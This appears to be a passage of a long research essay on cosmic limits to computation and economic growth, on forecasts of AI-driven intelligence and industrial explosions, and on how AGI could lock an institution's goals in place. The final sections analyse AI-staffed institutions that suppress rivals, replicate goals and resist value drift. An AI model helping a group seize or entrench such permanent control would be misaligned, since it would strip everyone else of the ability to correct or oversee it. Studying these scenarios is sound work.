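Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), estimated how much computing the universe could have done so far. He multiplied the energy of all the matter within the distance light has travelled since the Big Bang by the age of the universe, then divided by ħ. This gives ρc⁵t⁴/ħ, where ρ is the density of matter and t is the age of the universe. With a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years, the total is about 10^120 operations. Lloyd estimated the memory available at about 10^90 bits by calculating the entropy all this matter would have if it turned into radiation. If gravity can also store information, the figure could be as high as 10^120 bits, but checking this would require a full quantum theory of gravity.

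Both calculations give about 10^120 partly because they have a similar form. Apart from modest numerical factors, each total comes from dividing a length of time by the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, and squaring the result. Lloyd uses the age of the universe, and Krauss and Starkman use 1/H. Both happen to be about 14 billion years today.

Lloyd's total counts every interaction between particles as a computation, and nearly all of it is matter moving according to the laws of physics, so the match doesn't mean that half of all possible computing is already over. By his deliberately generous estimate, all the computers people had ever built had performed no more than about 2 × 10^31 operations.

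Krauss and Starkman also used their cap to conclude that Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every 18 months to two years, can't continue for more than 600 years. They don't show their working, but 1.35 × 10^120 is about 2^399, and 399 doublings at 18 months each take 599 years. This counts from a single bit. Starting from Lloyd's figure for real computers leaves about 295 doublings, or some 440 years. An error of a factor of a million in the cap would change the answer by only 30 years.

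In practice, the speed of light would end Moore's law much sooner. After 600 years, even machines travelling at light speed would have gone only 600 light years, but the cap includes energy from billions of light years away.

### Dyson's argument for endless thought

Krauss and Starkman's cap of about 10^120 bits relies on the universe becoming far colder than it is now. At 2.7 kelvin, the present temperature of the radiation that fills space, the same energy would erase only about 10^90 bits. If the universe kept cooling for ever, the energy needed to erase a bit would keep falling towards zero, and there might be no cap.

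The physicist Freeman Dyson argued in 1979 that life could use falling temperatures to think for ever on a finite supply of energy. He assumed that a mind doesn't depend on any particular material, and that cooling it slows it down in proportion. At half the temperature, a mind thinks half as fast and each thought takes half the energy, so it uses a quarter of the power. But its ability to radiate heat falls faster, with the cube of the temperature, so a mind that kept cooling would eventually be unable to get rid of its heat.

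Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the mind thinks for a shrinking fraction of the time and keeps radiating heat while it sleeps. Suppose its temperature and the fraction of time it spends awake both fall in proportion to t^(−p), where p is more than 1/3 and at most 1/2. The total amount of thought is then proportional to the integral of t^(−2p), which is infinite, while the total energy used is proportional to the integral of t^(−3p), which is finite. By Dyson's calculation, a society as complex as present-day humanity could last forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

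The discovery of accelerating expansion in 1998 undermined this argument. Krauss and Starkman, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000), explain that radiation from the cosmological horizon stops a mind from cooling indefinitely. Each thought therefore requires a minimum amount of energy, and a finite supply of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

They also argue that Dyson's plan would fail in any expanding universe. A hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, but every clock eventually breaks, and nobody would be awake to repair it. A finite system also has only finitely many states, so it can't have new thoughts forever. It must either erase old information, which takes energy, or repeat the same thoughts. Ord is less certain, and suggests that Dyson's scheme might work if the expansion of space stopped accelerating.

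### Whether to wait for a colder universe

The universe is now far warmer than 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin, the temperature at which it may stop cooling. Sandberg and colleagues argue that a civilisation that wants to compute as much as possible should gather its resources and then do almost nothing for about 1.4 trillion years, until the background radiation has cooled to this floor. Each joule would then erase about 10^30 times as many bits as today, so the mass of the Earth would be enough for more computing than a civilisation could do now by burning the entire observable universe.

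In their aestivation hypothesis, Sandberg and colleagues suggest that we see no aliens because they might be waiting for the universe to cool. The name comes from animals that aestivate, or sleep through hot summers.

Their own engineering estimates make the gain much smaller. Erasing a bit warms a computer, and the colder the computer is, the longer it takes to cool down again. Near the minimum temperature, a computer as big as a supercluster of galaxies would need 10^17 years to shed the heat from a single erasure. It would have enough energy for 10^115 erasures, but they would take 10^132 years at that rate. Protons may decay in roughly 10^34 years, which would destroy the computer long before it finished. Krauss and Starkman's 10^120 has the same problem because it assumes a computer running close to the horizon's temperature.

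Cooling also stops reducing errors below about 10^-8 kelvin, because bits then flip mostly through quantum tunnelling, in which a particle passes through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The supercluster-sized computer that Sandberg and colleagues consider more realistic runs at 10^-8 kelvin and erases 10^93 bits. That temperature is about 270 million times colder than today's background radiation, so waiting would multiply the computer's output by the same factor, which is far less than 10^30.

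Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) argue in *Comment on ‘The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi’s paradox’* that there is no reason to start waiting now. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the entropy from erased bits must go into the background radiation, but a civilisation could put it elsewhere.

Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold rock. An engine running on the heat that flows between them can power a machine that erases bits and pushes their entropy into the cold rock. This works until the rocks reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased is the increase in the rocks' total entropy divided by k ln 2. This number doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so the civilisation gains nothing by waiting for the sky to cool. The universe today is full of matter at very different temperatures, which could absorb enormous amounts of entropy in the same way.

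Waiting starts to help only when the civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference in temperature within it. After that, the sky is the only colder place left. If the matter has temperature M and heat capacity C, and the sky has temperature T, the civilisation can erase (C/(k ln 2)) × (M/T − 1 − ln(M/T)) bits. Waiting until the sky is a thousand times colder than the matter, instead of ten times colder, allows about 150 times as many erasures. A civilisation that used each tiny drop in the sky's temperature as soon as it happened could erase almost no bits.

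The reply seems right about the thermodynamics. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledged that a civilisation could erase information using something other than energy, but they assumed it would usually have to do work to create the store of order this requires. Bennett and colleagues point out that such a store already exists in nature. They are more cautious about the very distant future because their model leaves out complications such as the falling density of the background radiation.

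Both sides agree that the last of the energy allows the most computation if it is used in a cold universe, so their dispute affects timing more than the final total. If Sandberg and colleagues are right, a civilisation can leave most stars burning while it waits, since a typical star loses only about 0.07% of its mass as radiation. Bennett and colleagues think that letting heat escape into space wastes some of the universe's capacity for computing, and that the cooling of the sky is a further reason to take control of as much matter as possible. Their argument therefore gives a civilisation more reason to claim resources early, though they don't say that a short delay would lose much.

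### What changing dark energy would do to the cap

All the totals above that depend on the horizon assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, has a constant density. Cosmologists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. A constant density means that w is exactly −1. What matters for the cap is the value of w in the distant future:

| Long-run value of w | What space does | What a civilisation can reach |
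|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Expands so fast that it tears even atoms apart | A finite region, with a deadline |
| −1 | Expands exponentially | A finite region |
| Between −1 and −1/3 | Accelerates less than exponentially | A finite region |
| Above −1/3 | Stops accelerating | Any galaxy, given enough time |

The best evidence on whether dark energy changes comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart. Cosmologists can work out how fast space was expanding by measuring how large this distance appears at different times in the past.

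DESI's 2025 results favour dark energy that changes over time. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports a preference of 3.1 sigma when those results are combined with measurements of the microwave background. Chance alone would produce a three-sigma result about once in 370 tries, and physicists usually want five sigma before announcing a discovery. Adding observations of supernovae, whose brightness indicates their distance, gave 2.8, 3.8 or 4.2 sigma, depending on which of three catalogues DESI's researchers used.

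The 4.2-sigma result relied on a supernova catalogue from the Dark Energy Survey, whose members have since recalibrated their data and now get 3.2 sigma. *Study of dynamical dark energy* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tried five formulas for how w might change, with three supernova catalogues, and found between 2.1 and 3.7 sigma. The review *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) also stresses that the choice of supernovae can greatly weaken the evidence. The evidence is strong enough to take changing dark energy seriously, but not to abandon the standard model.

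If dark energy is changing, the data suggest that w was below −1 in the past and is above −1 now. But an exchange of energy between dark matter and dark energy could make w appear to cross −1 even if it never did, according to *Reassessing Evidence for Dark-Sector Interactions with Dynamical Dark Energy and DESI DR2* (2026).

Even if w has been rising, the acceleration may not end. The most common formula is w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the size of space relative to today and w₀ and wₐ are constants that researchers fit to the data. With the values that the data favour, w keeps rising as space grows and eventually passes −1/3, which would end the acceleration. But cosmologists chose this formula because it describes the past simply, and observations of the past can't show that it will hold when space is ten times larger. Dark energy could just as well settle at a new constant density.

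In that case, there would still be a cap, but at a different level. Sivanandam (2010), in *A Computational Anthropic Principle*, shows that the amount of information a universe can process is roughly inversely proportional to its density of dark energy. If the density fell to a thousandth of its present value and stayed there, the cap would rise from about 10^120 to 10^123. If w stayed below −1 instead, the horizon's temperature would rise over time, so it would be better to compute early. Krauss and Starkman find that for w = −1.2, machines computing locally could do up to 10^10 times as much computation as a central computer.

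If the acceleration stopped, Premise 1 would need a different defence. Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilisation could still collect only a finite amount of energy. Expansion keeps thinning matter out, so collectors would find less and less in each volume of space. A larger collector could pull matter in by gravity, but in most expanding universes any object's gravity can overcome the expansion only out to a limited distance. In a universe where ever larger structures keep forming, gravity would not be limited in this way, but the collected matter would eventually collapse into a black hole. Ord adds that most matter may have decayed by the time anyone arrived, and that other civilisations would probably have claimed some of the rest. These are good reasons to expect a limit, but they depend on more assumptions than the horizon does.

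### What new technology and physics could change

The cap of 10^120 is far more likely to overestimate than underestimate what a civilisation will actually achieve. It falls to about 10^93 if spacecraft reach only a tenth of light speed, 98% of matter is useless, black holes convert 5.7% of the rest into energy, and computers can't run below 10^-8 kelvin. Most of the reduction comes from the temperature limit. The result is still a hundred million times Bostrom's estimate of 10^85 operations for the cosmic endowment, which he gave as a minimum.

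A few possibilities would raise or remove the cap. Dark energy already makes up about 69% of the energy in the reachable region, and its total amount grows as space expands. If someone could extract it, the supply of energy would have no limit, but Sandberg and colleagues think it is unusable in principle. Krauss and Starkman argue that the horizon's radiation wouldn't help either, because a machine that ran on it would need something colder to work against, and keeping anything that cold would take more energy than the machine produced.

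Krauss and Starkman mention that a civilization might get around the limit on computation by creating new universes, perhaps inside black holes, and sending information into them. They call this vastly more speculative than the rest of their argument, and nobody knows whether the laws of physics allow it.

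## Why growth must slow, and how soon AI could bring that about

Growth has to slow long before a civilisation uses up everything it can reach, because the matter it can collect grows at most with the cube of time. Settlers leaving Earth in every direction at the speed of light would reach a volume of 4πt³/3 cubic light years after t years.

Cubic growth produces enormous totals, but its percentage rate keeps falling. The growth rate of t³ is 3/t, which is 0.3% a year after 1,000 years of expansion and 0.003% a year after 100,000. Settlers who had been expanding for 1,000 years would need another 260 to double their holdings, and after 100,000 years they would need another 26,000. An economy growing at a steady 2% doubles every 35 years. Matter is also unevenly distributed, and for the next two million years or so, nobody from Earth can reach any large galaxy except the Milky Way.

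### How much growth the Milky Way could support

At 2% a year, Sandberg and Manheim calculate, the world economy would be 10^860 times its present size after 100,000 years, which is roughly how long light takes to cross the Milky Way. They then worked out what growth rate the galaxy could support. They valued everything humanity could invest today at $50 quadrillion, imagined turning the galaxy's entire mass into something valuable, and calculated the annual return over 100,000 years. Their assumptions become more and more generous:

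| What the Milky Way's mass becomes | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, at about $5 a milligram | 0.075% |
| 4 × 10^40 people, each producing $1 million a year | 0.08% |
| The same people, each producing as much as the whole world does now | 0.1% |
| The same people, each producing 10^100 dollars a year | 0.3% |
| The same again, but within 60,000 years | 0.51% |

The people in these examples need no food, air or planets, and most of them would have to be made of dark matter. The starting figure also seems to be ten times too high, since $100 trillion a year discounted at 2% is worth $5 quadrillion, not $50 quadrillion. But over 100,000 years, that error changes the growth rate by only about 0.002 percentage points. Even multiplying everyone's output by 10^86, as in the fourth row, adds only 0.2 points.

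In *Limits To Growth*, a 2009 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson assumed that the economy doubles every fifteen years, somewhat faster than it does today. After 10,000 years it would be 10^200 times as large. The Milky Way contains about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^140 people at today's average living standard, or one person living 10^140 times as well.

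### Whether value could keep growing without more matter

Bryan Caplan, another economist, objected in 2009 on the economics website Econlib that economics "is about value, not matter." He argued that if people accepted virtual goods as substitutes for real ones, everyone could rule a simulated utopia, and a shortage of atoms need not stop growth. In a second post, he imagined a universe containing one person and one perfect virtual reality machine, in which whatever the person thinks happens. He asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours.

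Caplan is right that value does not depend on weight. A memory card weighs the same whether it holds a great film or random noise. But Hanson's numbers require far larger increases in value than better films would bring, and he used a gamble to show how much larger.

Suppose a person living at subsistence level can either rise to today's average living standard, about twenty times higher, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive a living standard 10^140 times higher if every die shows a 1. Suppose also that well-being rises with the square root of income, so quadrupling income doubles well-being. The certain option makes the person about 4.5 times as well off. The gamble multiplies their well-being by 10^70 with a probability of 10^-69, which makes them more than ten times as well off on average, so they should roll the dice. Hanson thinks no human experience could be worth such odds. He asks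 whether Caplan's virtual god, starting from an ordinary life, would bet half his income on an arbitrarily small chance of getting into the machine.

The gamble looks this absurd only because of the assumption that well-being rises with the square root of income. Economists often assume instead that it rises with the logarithm. The person would then need a chance of about 1% before preferring the gamble, which is quite reasonable, and incomes could keep growing without requiring impossibly high well-being.

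Someone with an income 10^140 times subsistence could buy all the necessities of life with one part in 10^140 of it. The physicist Thomas Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), argues that necessities cannot become this cheap if their supply has stopped growing. Suppose physical goods make up half of the economy when their supply levels off, while total output continues to grow tenfold every century. Physical goods would be 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Eventually one person could buy the world's entire food supply with a small part of their income and then raise the price. Because everyone has to eat, food would settle at some minimum share of spending, and the rest of the economy could no longer outgrow it. The same would be true of electricity for minds that ran as software, because they would need it to run.

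In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Holden Karnofsky tries to be as generous as possible to Caplan's side. At 2% growth, the economy would take about 8,200 years to exceed one of today's world economies per atom in the galaxy. Karnofsky therefore supposes that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year, that a person could have a whole year of such seconds, and that every atom in the galaxy could be such a person. At the same growth rate, the economy would exceed even this total in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150, but he counts ten times too many seconds in a year.) For growth to continue another 1,200 years, each atom's year would have to become about 20 billion times more valuable.

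Karnofsky admits that this does not prove such growth impossible. But the present trend is only a couple of centuries old, and he sees no good reason to expect it to last another hundred centuries. Value per atom can probably rise a great deal, perhaps long after the supply of matter has stopped growing quickly, but it seems very unlikely to rise at anything like today's rate for 10,000 years.

### Whether a slowdown makes the time before it decisive

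If growth must slow this much, we live in a short and unusual period. MacAskill considers this as one possible reason to think our time might be especially influential. But an unusual period need not be decisive. People grow fastest in infancy and stop growing in their late teens, but many choose a career or change their religion well after that.

A slowdown may be far off, and it does not by itself make earlier choices irreversible. Sandberg and Manheim say that the argument for a decisive period also requires that the kind of growth a civilisation chooses during its exponential phase changes its course in a way that later choices will not. They consider this plausible but not certain.

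The argument that fast growth makes a period decisive must therefore also assume that choices made during that period have effects that people cannot or will not undo after growth slows, and that later choices matter much less. This assumption could be false because a later civilisation reconsiders everything, for instance during a long reflection, or because people keep having chances to determine the long-run future long after growth has slowed. Vinding's *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion* notes that values could also become locked in while growth is slow.

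Magnus Vinding does offer a reason to think the extra premise might be true. He compares civilisation to a balloon with shifting patterns on its surface. Patterns present while the balloon inflates grow with it, while later ones stay small. A civilisation is also much harder to change as a whole once it covers countless star systems. But he does not treat the analogy as proof. Small changes might matter most when growth is largest in absolute rather than percentage terms, or might have mattered most in the distant past, when each person made up a much larger share of humanity.

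The balloon analogy depends on the patterns surviving after inflation stops. The physical limits that end growth give no reason to expect that they will. A rule may reach a million star systems because its authors got there first, but it lasts only if the people in those systems keep it or something makes them keep it.

### How soon growth could reach its limits

The date of the slowdown depends mostly on how quickly the economy grows before it. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10^13 watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is 19 trillion times as much. Since 2^44 is about 18 trillion, energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's full output:

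| Growth in energy use | Time to reach the Sun's full output |
|---|---|
| 2.3% a year | About 1,300 years |
| Doubling every two years | About 88 years |
| Doubling every year | About 44 years |
| Doubling every 15 days | Under two years |

The first rate is close to the average of the past century. Murphy chose it because it gives a convenient factor of ten every hundred years. The last rate comes from Hanson, who looked at how growth sped up in earlier economic transitions and predicted that the world economy could start doubling every week or two within about seventy years. Vinding quotes Caplan calling this "the single craziest claim" in Hanson's book on the subject.

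Growth could not continue at any of these rates for long after that. Matching the energy output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way would take only another 37 doublings, or about 1,100 years at 2.3%, but light needs tens of thousands of years to reach the far side of the galaxy. So the faster an economy grows, the sooner its growth must end. If AI made economic output double every year, the slowdown that seemed more than a thousand years away could come within the lifetime of people already born.

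### How AI might speed up research and then industry

The proposed acceleration consists of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the work of researchers, and an industrial explosion, in which they direct robots that build more robots.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts its case with how fast research effort can grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, because it takes decades to raise and train a scientist, but AI companies can run as many copies of a trained model as their chips allow. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would multiply the number of AIs doing research by about 25 every year.

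While AI does only a small share of research, its rapid growth has little effect on the total. But suppose AI and human researchers each contribute one unit of effort. If the trends continued for another year, the humans would contribute 1.04 units and the AI systems 25, so total effort would have grown thirteenfold. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that AI would probably bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They expect the gains to be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could speed up a great deal, while drug development and particle physics would still need slow or expensive experiments.

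More research does not by itself produce more steel or electricity. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes how growth could spread to physical production in three stages. At first, AI would direct human workers. An electrician guided by AI through a headset could do jobs that now require years of experience, and Forethought guesses that better direction, better-run companies and more people moving into manual work could raise physical output about tenfold. Robots would then take over the manual work, including making more robots. In the last stage, very small machines would build things almost as fast as physics allows. Fruit fly populations can double in days, which suggests that the number of small, self-copying machines might eventually double in days or weeks.

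The most detailed estimate for the robot stage comes from *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Binder started with the US government's tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity, ore and machinery needed to make aluminium, and the aluminium needed to make an aircraft. He replaced workers with robots and chips, then applied the mathematician John von Neumann's method for finding the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts all its output back into production. He found that the economy could double its physical output roughly every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

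This seems startling because physical output now takes decades to double. Binder's explanation is that an extra factory is useless today without people to run it. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If factories could also make their own workers, owners would have reason to reinvest far more. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock, doing a job that pays $30 an hour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

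Forethought gets a similar answer by a cruder method. Each year, US manufacturers produce goods worth about half as much as all their buildings and machines. If they put all of that output into expanding, they would double their buildings and machines in about two years, and better management by AI could shorten that to a year or less.

Binder's calculation is useful because it assumes no new science, only AI that can do human work and operate machines, but it describes an economy that has already automated everything. Reaching that point would take time because robots and the tools for making them would be scarce. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, and then another two to double again. An economy that avoided fossil fuels would also grow more slowly even after full automation, with a doubling time closer to two years than one. The person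 who reposted Moorhouse (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analysis shows that such growth is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is.

### How much of the growth could happen on Earth

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, so a growing industry would eventually overheat the Earth even if it emitted no greenhouse gases. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, give a simple formula for the warming:

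ΔT/T₀ = (1 + 4Q/((1 − A)S))^(1/4) − 1

Here T₀ is the planet's normal surface temperature, about 288 kelvin for Earth, and ΔT is the rise above it. Q is the waste heat per square metre, S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and A is the fraction of sunlight that the planet reflects, about 0.3. The fourth root appears because a planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

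Waste heat now averages only 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the warming effect of greenhouse gases. But about 500 times as much waste heat would warm the planet by 6°C, which Balbi and Lingam think might be enough to cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. Energy use would reach that level in about 270 years if it grew by 2.3% a year, or in nine years if it doubled every year. Three more doublings would bring the warming to about 42°C, at which point Earth could start losing its water to space.

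Solar power would help, because panels mostly absorb sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. For the same amount of power, perfectly black and perfectly efficient panels would add about 30% as much heat as nuclear or fossil energy. That allows fewer than two extra doublings of power use, and real panels would add more heat.

Only about nine to eleven of the 44 doublings between present energy use and the Sun's full output could happen on Earth without severe warming. The rest would require industry in space. Binder's tables show what American industries needed in 2017, when none of them built power stations in orbit or mined asteroids for metal. His figures make an economy hundreds of times larger than today's look feasible within a decade or two of full automation, but they are much weaker evidence that growth could continue at the same pace for another thirty doublings.

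*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, similarly criticizes many forecasts for assuming that a large population of brilliant AIs would produce near-light-speed spacecraft or swarms of solar collectors around the Sun within a few years. It argues that the time needed depends on how hard those things are to build, which hardly anyone has tried to estimate. Epoch AI still thinks it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they had automated AI research.

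Epoch AI recommends choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI systems can do and how many there are, and then working out how long those systems would take to build it. Similar theoretical work has been done before. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg used a published probe design and a procedure for taking planets apart to argue that humanity could, within decades, launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe, but they did not ask how much sooner AI would make this possible. Epoch AI could think of only one public study that includes AI in the calculation, Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could double in weeks.

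### Reasons to doubt that growth will speed up

Vinding thinks a growth explosion is not the most likely outcome. He points out that most economists expect growth to decline, that scientific progress has slowed relative to the effort put into it, and that the world's fastest supercomputers have fallen well behind their earlier trend. Many technologies also have little room left to improve. Electric motors, for example, are already about 90% efficient, so no invention can raise their efficiency tenfold.

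Vinding's best evidence is that growth rates, which rose as the economy got larger through most of economic history, have fallen since 1965. The world economy has doubled three times since then, but its growth rate has dropped from about 6% a year to about 3%. Vinding thinks the fastest growth in human history may already be over. Growth in energy use has also weakened over the past fifty years, and because cheap fossil fuels drove most of that growth, Murphy thinks total use may peak within decades.

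Some of these points are out of date. Vinding wrote that the computing used in the largest AI training runs no longer seemed to be growing after 2018, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that it has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. The limits on efficiency also matter less than they seem to, because the economy Binder describes grows by building more motors of the same quality. Economists' forecasts deserve some weight, but Binder argues that their standard models assume workers can't be manufactured, an assumption AGI would make false. A widely cited analysis by a Nobel laureate predicted that AI would add only about 1% to US output over ten years. Binder says the estimate was that low largely because the analysis assumed AI would stay at its 2023 level.

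The slowdown since 1965 is harder to dismiss. It happened during decades of rapid progress in computing, which shows that a technology can transform daily life without speeding up overall growth. But computers in that period helped workers without replacing all of them. If a few essential tasks still need people, they could hold back everything else. Binder replies that if people had to do one task in twenty, production could still grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because everyone freed from the other nineteen could do the remaining one. This reply is less persuasive if the remaining task takes years to learn, as brain surgery does.

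### What has happened so far

By late 2026, AI was clearly doing important research. AI systems produced the new algorithms described earlier for 3-SAT and matrix multiplication, problems that people had studied for decades. Binder wrote in August 2026 that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. These examples come from mathematics and software, where *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicted that progress would speed up most. They are weaker evidence about fields that depend on experiments. Binder also reported that his attempts to automate his job had failed.

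Physical production has shown no comparable change. Output still takes decades to double, and the world's stock of robots most recently doubled in six years, according to Forethought. Both sides would expect roughly this at this stage, because the industrial explosion is supposed to begin only after AI can do most human work. Even then, gross domestic product might not reveal the explosion, because automation could make goods so cheap that their measured value barely rose. Epoch AI notes that official growth could even fall during an explosion of physical output. The number of robots and the supply of electricity would be better indicators.

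Electricity supply may also limit how far the intelligence explosion can go before industry catches up. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that developers could make the largest training runs about 10,000 times larger before they ran into limits on power and other inputs. If training runs grew 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years. Growth in the computing used to run models faces a similar limit. At 2.5-fold a year, it would reach almost 10,000-fold in a decade, while electricity generation takes four years to double even in Binder's model of a robot boom. Data centres could take a larger share of the existing supply for a while, and more efficient chips and algorithms would help. But if AI still could not do most research by the early 2030s, further progress would probably have to rely more on better methods than on larger computers.

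Yearly doubling of output within a few decades therefore seems a serious possibility, though not a certainty. It would also make small leads much more important. At 3% growth, a country two years ahead of an otherwise equal rival produces about 6% more. If output doubles every year, as Binder points out, the same lead means producing four times as much, and much of that could be weapons. A country with such a lead might be able to impose its choices on everyone else. But its advantage would shrink once it ran out of room to grow and its rivals caught up, unless it had already used its lead to stop them.

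## How AI could keep an institution's goals fixed for millions of years

A country that used a lead in AI to stop its rivals would still face threats from its own officials, soldiers and heirs. Governments with no serious foreign enemy have fallen because a general changed sides or a new leader had different goals. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) explains how AGI could remove these threats too.

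Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. It might enforce a ban on certain weapons, keep decisions democratic, honour one religion, or do whatever a particular group of people would have wanted. Finnveden et al. claim only that this is feasible, and they discuss only briefly whether anyone would do it.

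The institution would store its goals in a mind that can answer questions, and protect that mind with error correction and copies kept far apart. It would give every essential job to AI systems that share its goals, and restart the original mind to judge new kinds of cases. It would also stop any rival from growing strong enough to overthrow it.

### Storing goals in a mind

A written constitution leaves out most of what its authors thought. Nobody can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought of gene editing, because they didn't record enough of their views. Judges and priests have to fill the gaps, and over the centuries their own opinions enter the interpretation.

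An institution could consult a stored mind about cases its written goals don't cover. If engineers learned to copy a human brain into software, called whole-brain emulation, the institution could store copies of its founders' minds and ask them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect AGI to arrive before emulation, so they mostly consider an AI built for the purpose. The founders could spend years discussing difficult cases with it, such as whether a ban on biological weapons covers a vaccine laboratory. They could also leave it a huge record of their opinions, which it could use to predict their views on anything they had missed. MacAskill compares this to replacing the US Supreme Court with the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

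AI developers already face a small version of the choice between relying on a text and relying on a mind. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes how Anthropic's constitution for its models compares rules, which are predictable but work poorly in unforeseen situations, with judgment, which can adapt to them. That adaptability is useful in an assistant but could undermine lock-in, because a mind with enough judgment to apply an old goal to a new world may also have enough to conclude that the goal was a mistake.

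### Protecting the data

Computer memory occasionally has errors, such as accidentally flipped bits. The simplest protection is to keep several copies, compare them regularly, and restore any copy that differs from the majority.

Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of failing between one repair and the next, and the copies fail independently. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same period. The chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. For any odd number of copies n, each with failure probability p, the chance that a majority fails is the sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k) over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n.

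| Copies | Chance that the majority fails between repairs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.001% |
| 15 | 6 × 10^-13 |
| 25 | 5 × 10^-20 |

With one repair a year, a set of 15 copies would have about a 0.06% chance of failing within a billion years. Over a trillion years the chance would be about 45%, but using 25 copies would cut it to one in 20 million. Protecting data for a very long time therefore takes few resources, because the resources needed grow in proportion to the number of copies while the risk falls exponentially.

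The noisy-channel theorem shows that codes more efficient than plain copying can make the chance of error in a long enough stored message as small as desired, while lengthening the message by only a constant factor. Calculations also need protection, because an error in one step spoils those that follow. An institution could run each step on several machines and use the most common answer. The number of machines needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation with a trillion steps needs only about twice as many machines as one with a million.

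All these figures hold only if errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer damages every copy inside it, so the copies have to be far apart, and eventually on different planets.

An AI institution should survive natural disasters much better than a human civilisation would. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation. At that rate, a human civilisation would have about a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by filling the sky with dust, which kills crops, but computers can run on nuclear power. They also don't catch human diseases.

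Keeping copies far apart does not protect against a flaw they all share. If a design fault had a one-in-a-million chance each year of making all the copies fail together, the institution would have about a 63% chance of failing within a million years, however many copies it kept.

The goals of an AI's copies can also change together when every machine is working perfectly. Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its program correctly. But if an AI learns something true and its goals shift as a result, every copy that learns the same thing may shift in the same way, and a vote among them would not detect the change.

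### Replacing human staff

Every regime so far has needed human soldiers, police and administrators, and many have fallen because these people rebelled or stood aside while others did. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI supporters would be much easier to make permanently loyal than human ones. Most people care about survival, status or sex as well as their employer's goals, but engineers who understood AI well enough could build systems without such competing desires.

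Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "aligned AI" to mean AI that is good at pursuing the institution's goals and never deliberately works against them. Such AI can still make mistakes, but they are very unlikely to destroy every copy of everything important, so an institution staffed entirely by aligned AI could recover from them.

Nobody yet knows how to build AGI that is reliably aligned. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The AI need not be much more capable than a human. It can run slowly and be expensive to inspect, since a dominant institution can forbid faster systems that it trusts less. Its values also need not match those of the institution's founders perfectly. An AI that enforces a weapons ban can misjudge a few borderline cases as long as it stops all the flagrant ones.

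However, only an institution that already dominates the world is free to use slow, expensive AI. A country still competing for that position might lose if it insisted on understanding its AI systems thoroughly. It would have to win with systems it trusted less, or depend on human staff for longer.

### Restarting the original mind

The AI staff would have to keep learning to do their job, and learning may cause value drift, just as people's values change when they hear a new argument. People's values also change when they age, go hungry or come under social pressure, but developers could probably avoid building those weaknesses into an AI.

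If engineers could keep an AI's goals separate from the rest of its thinking, it could learn new facts without changing its goals. But an AI's values might instead be spread across many habits and intuitions, as people's seem to be. Goals also depend on concepts that can change. An AI told to protect every person might have to rethink what a person is after meeting software minds that can split in two and merge again.

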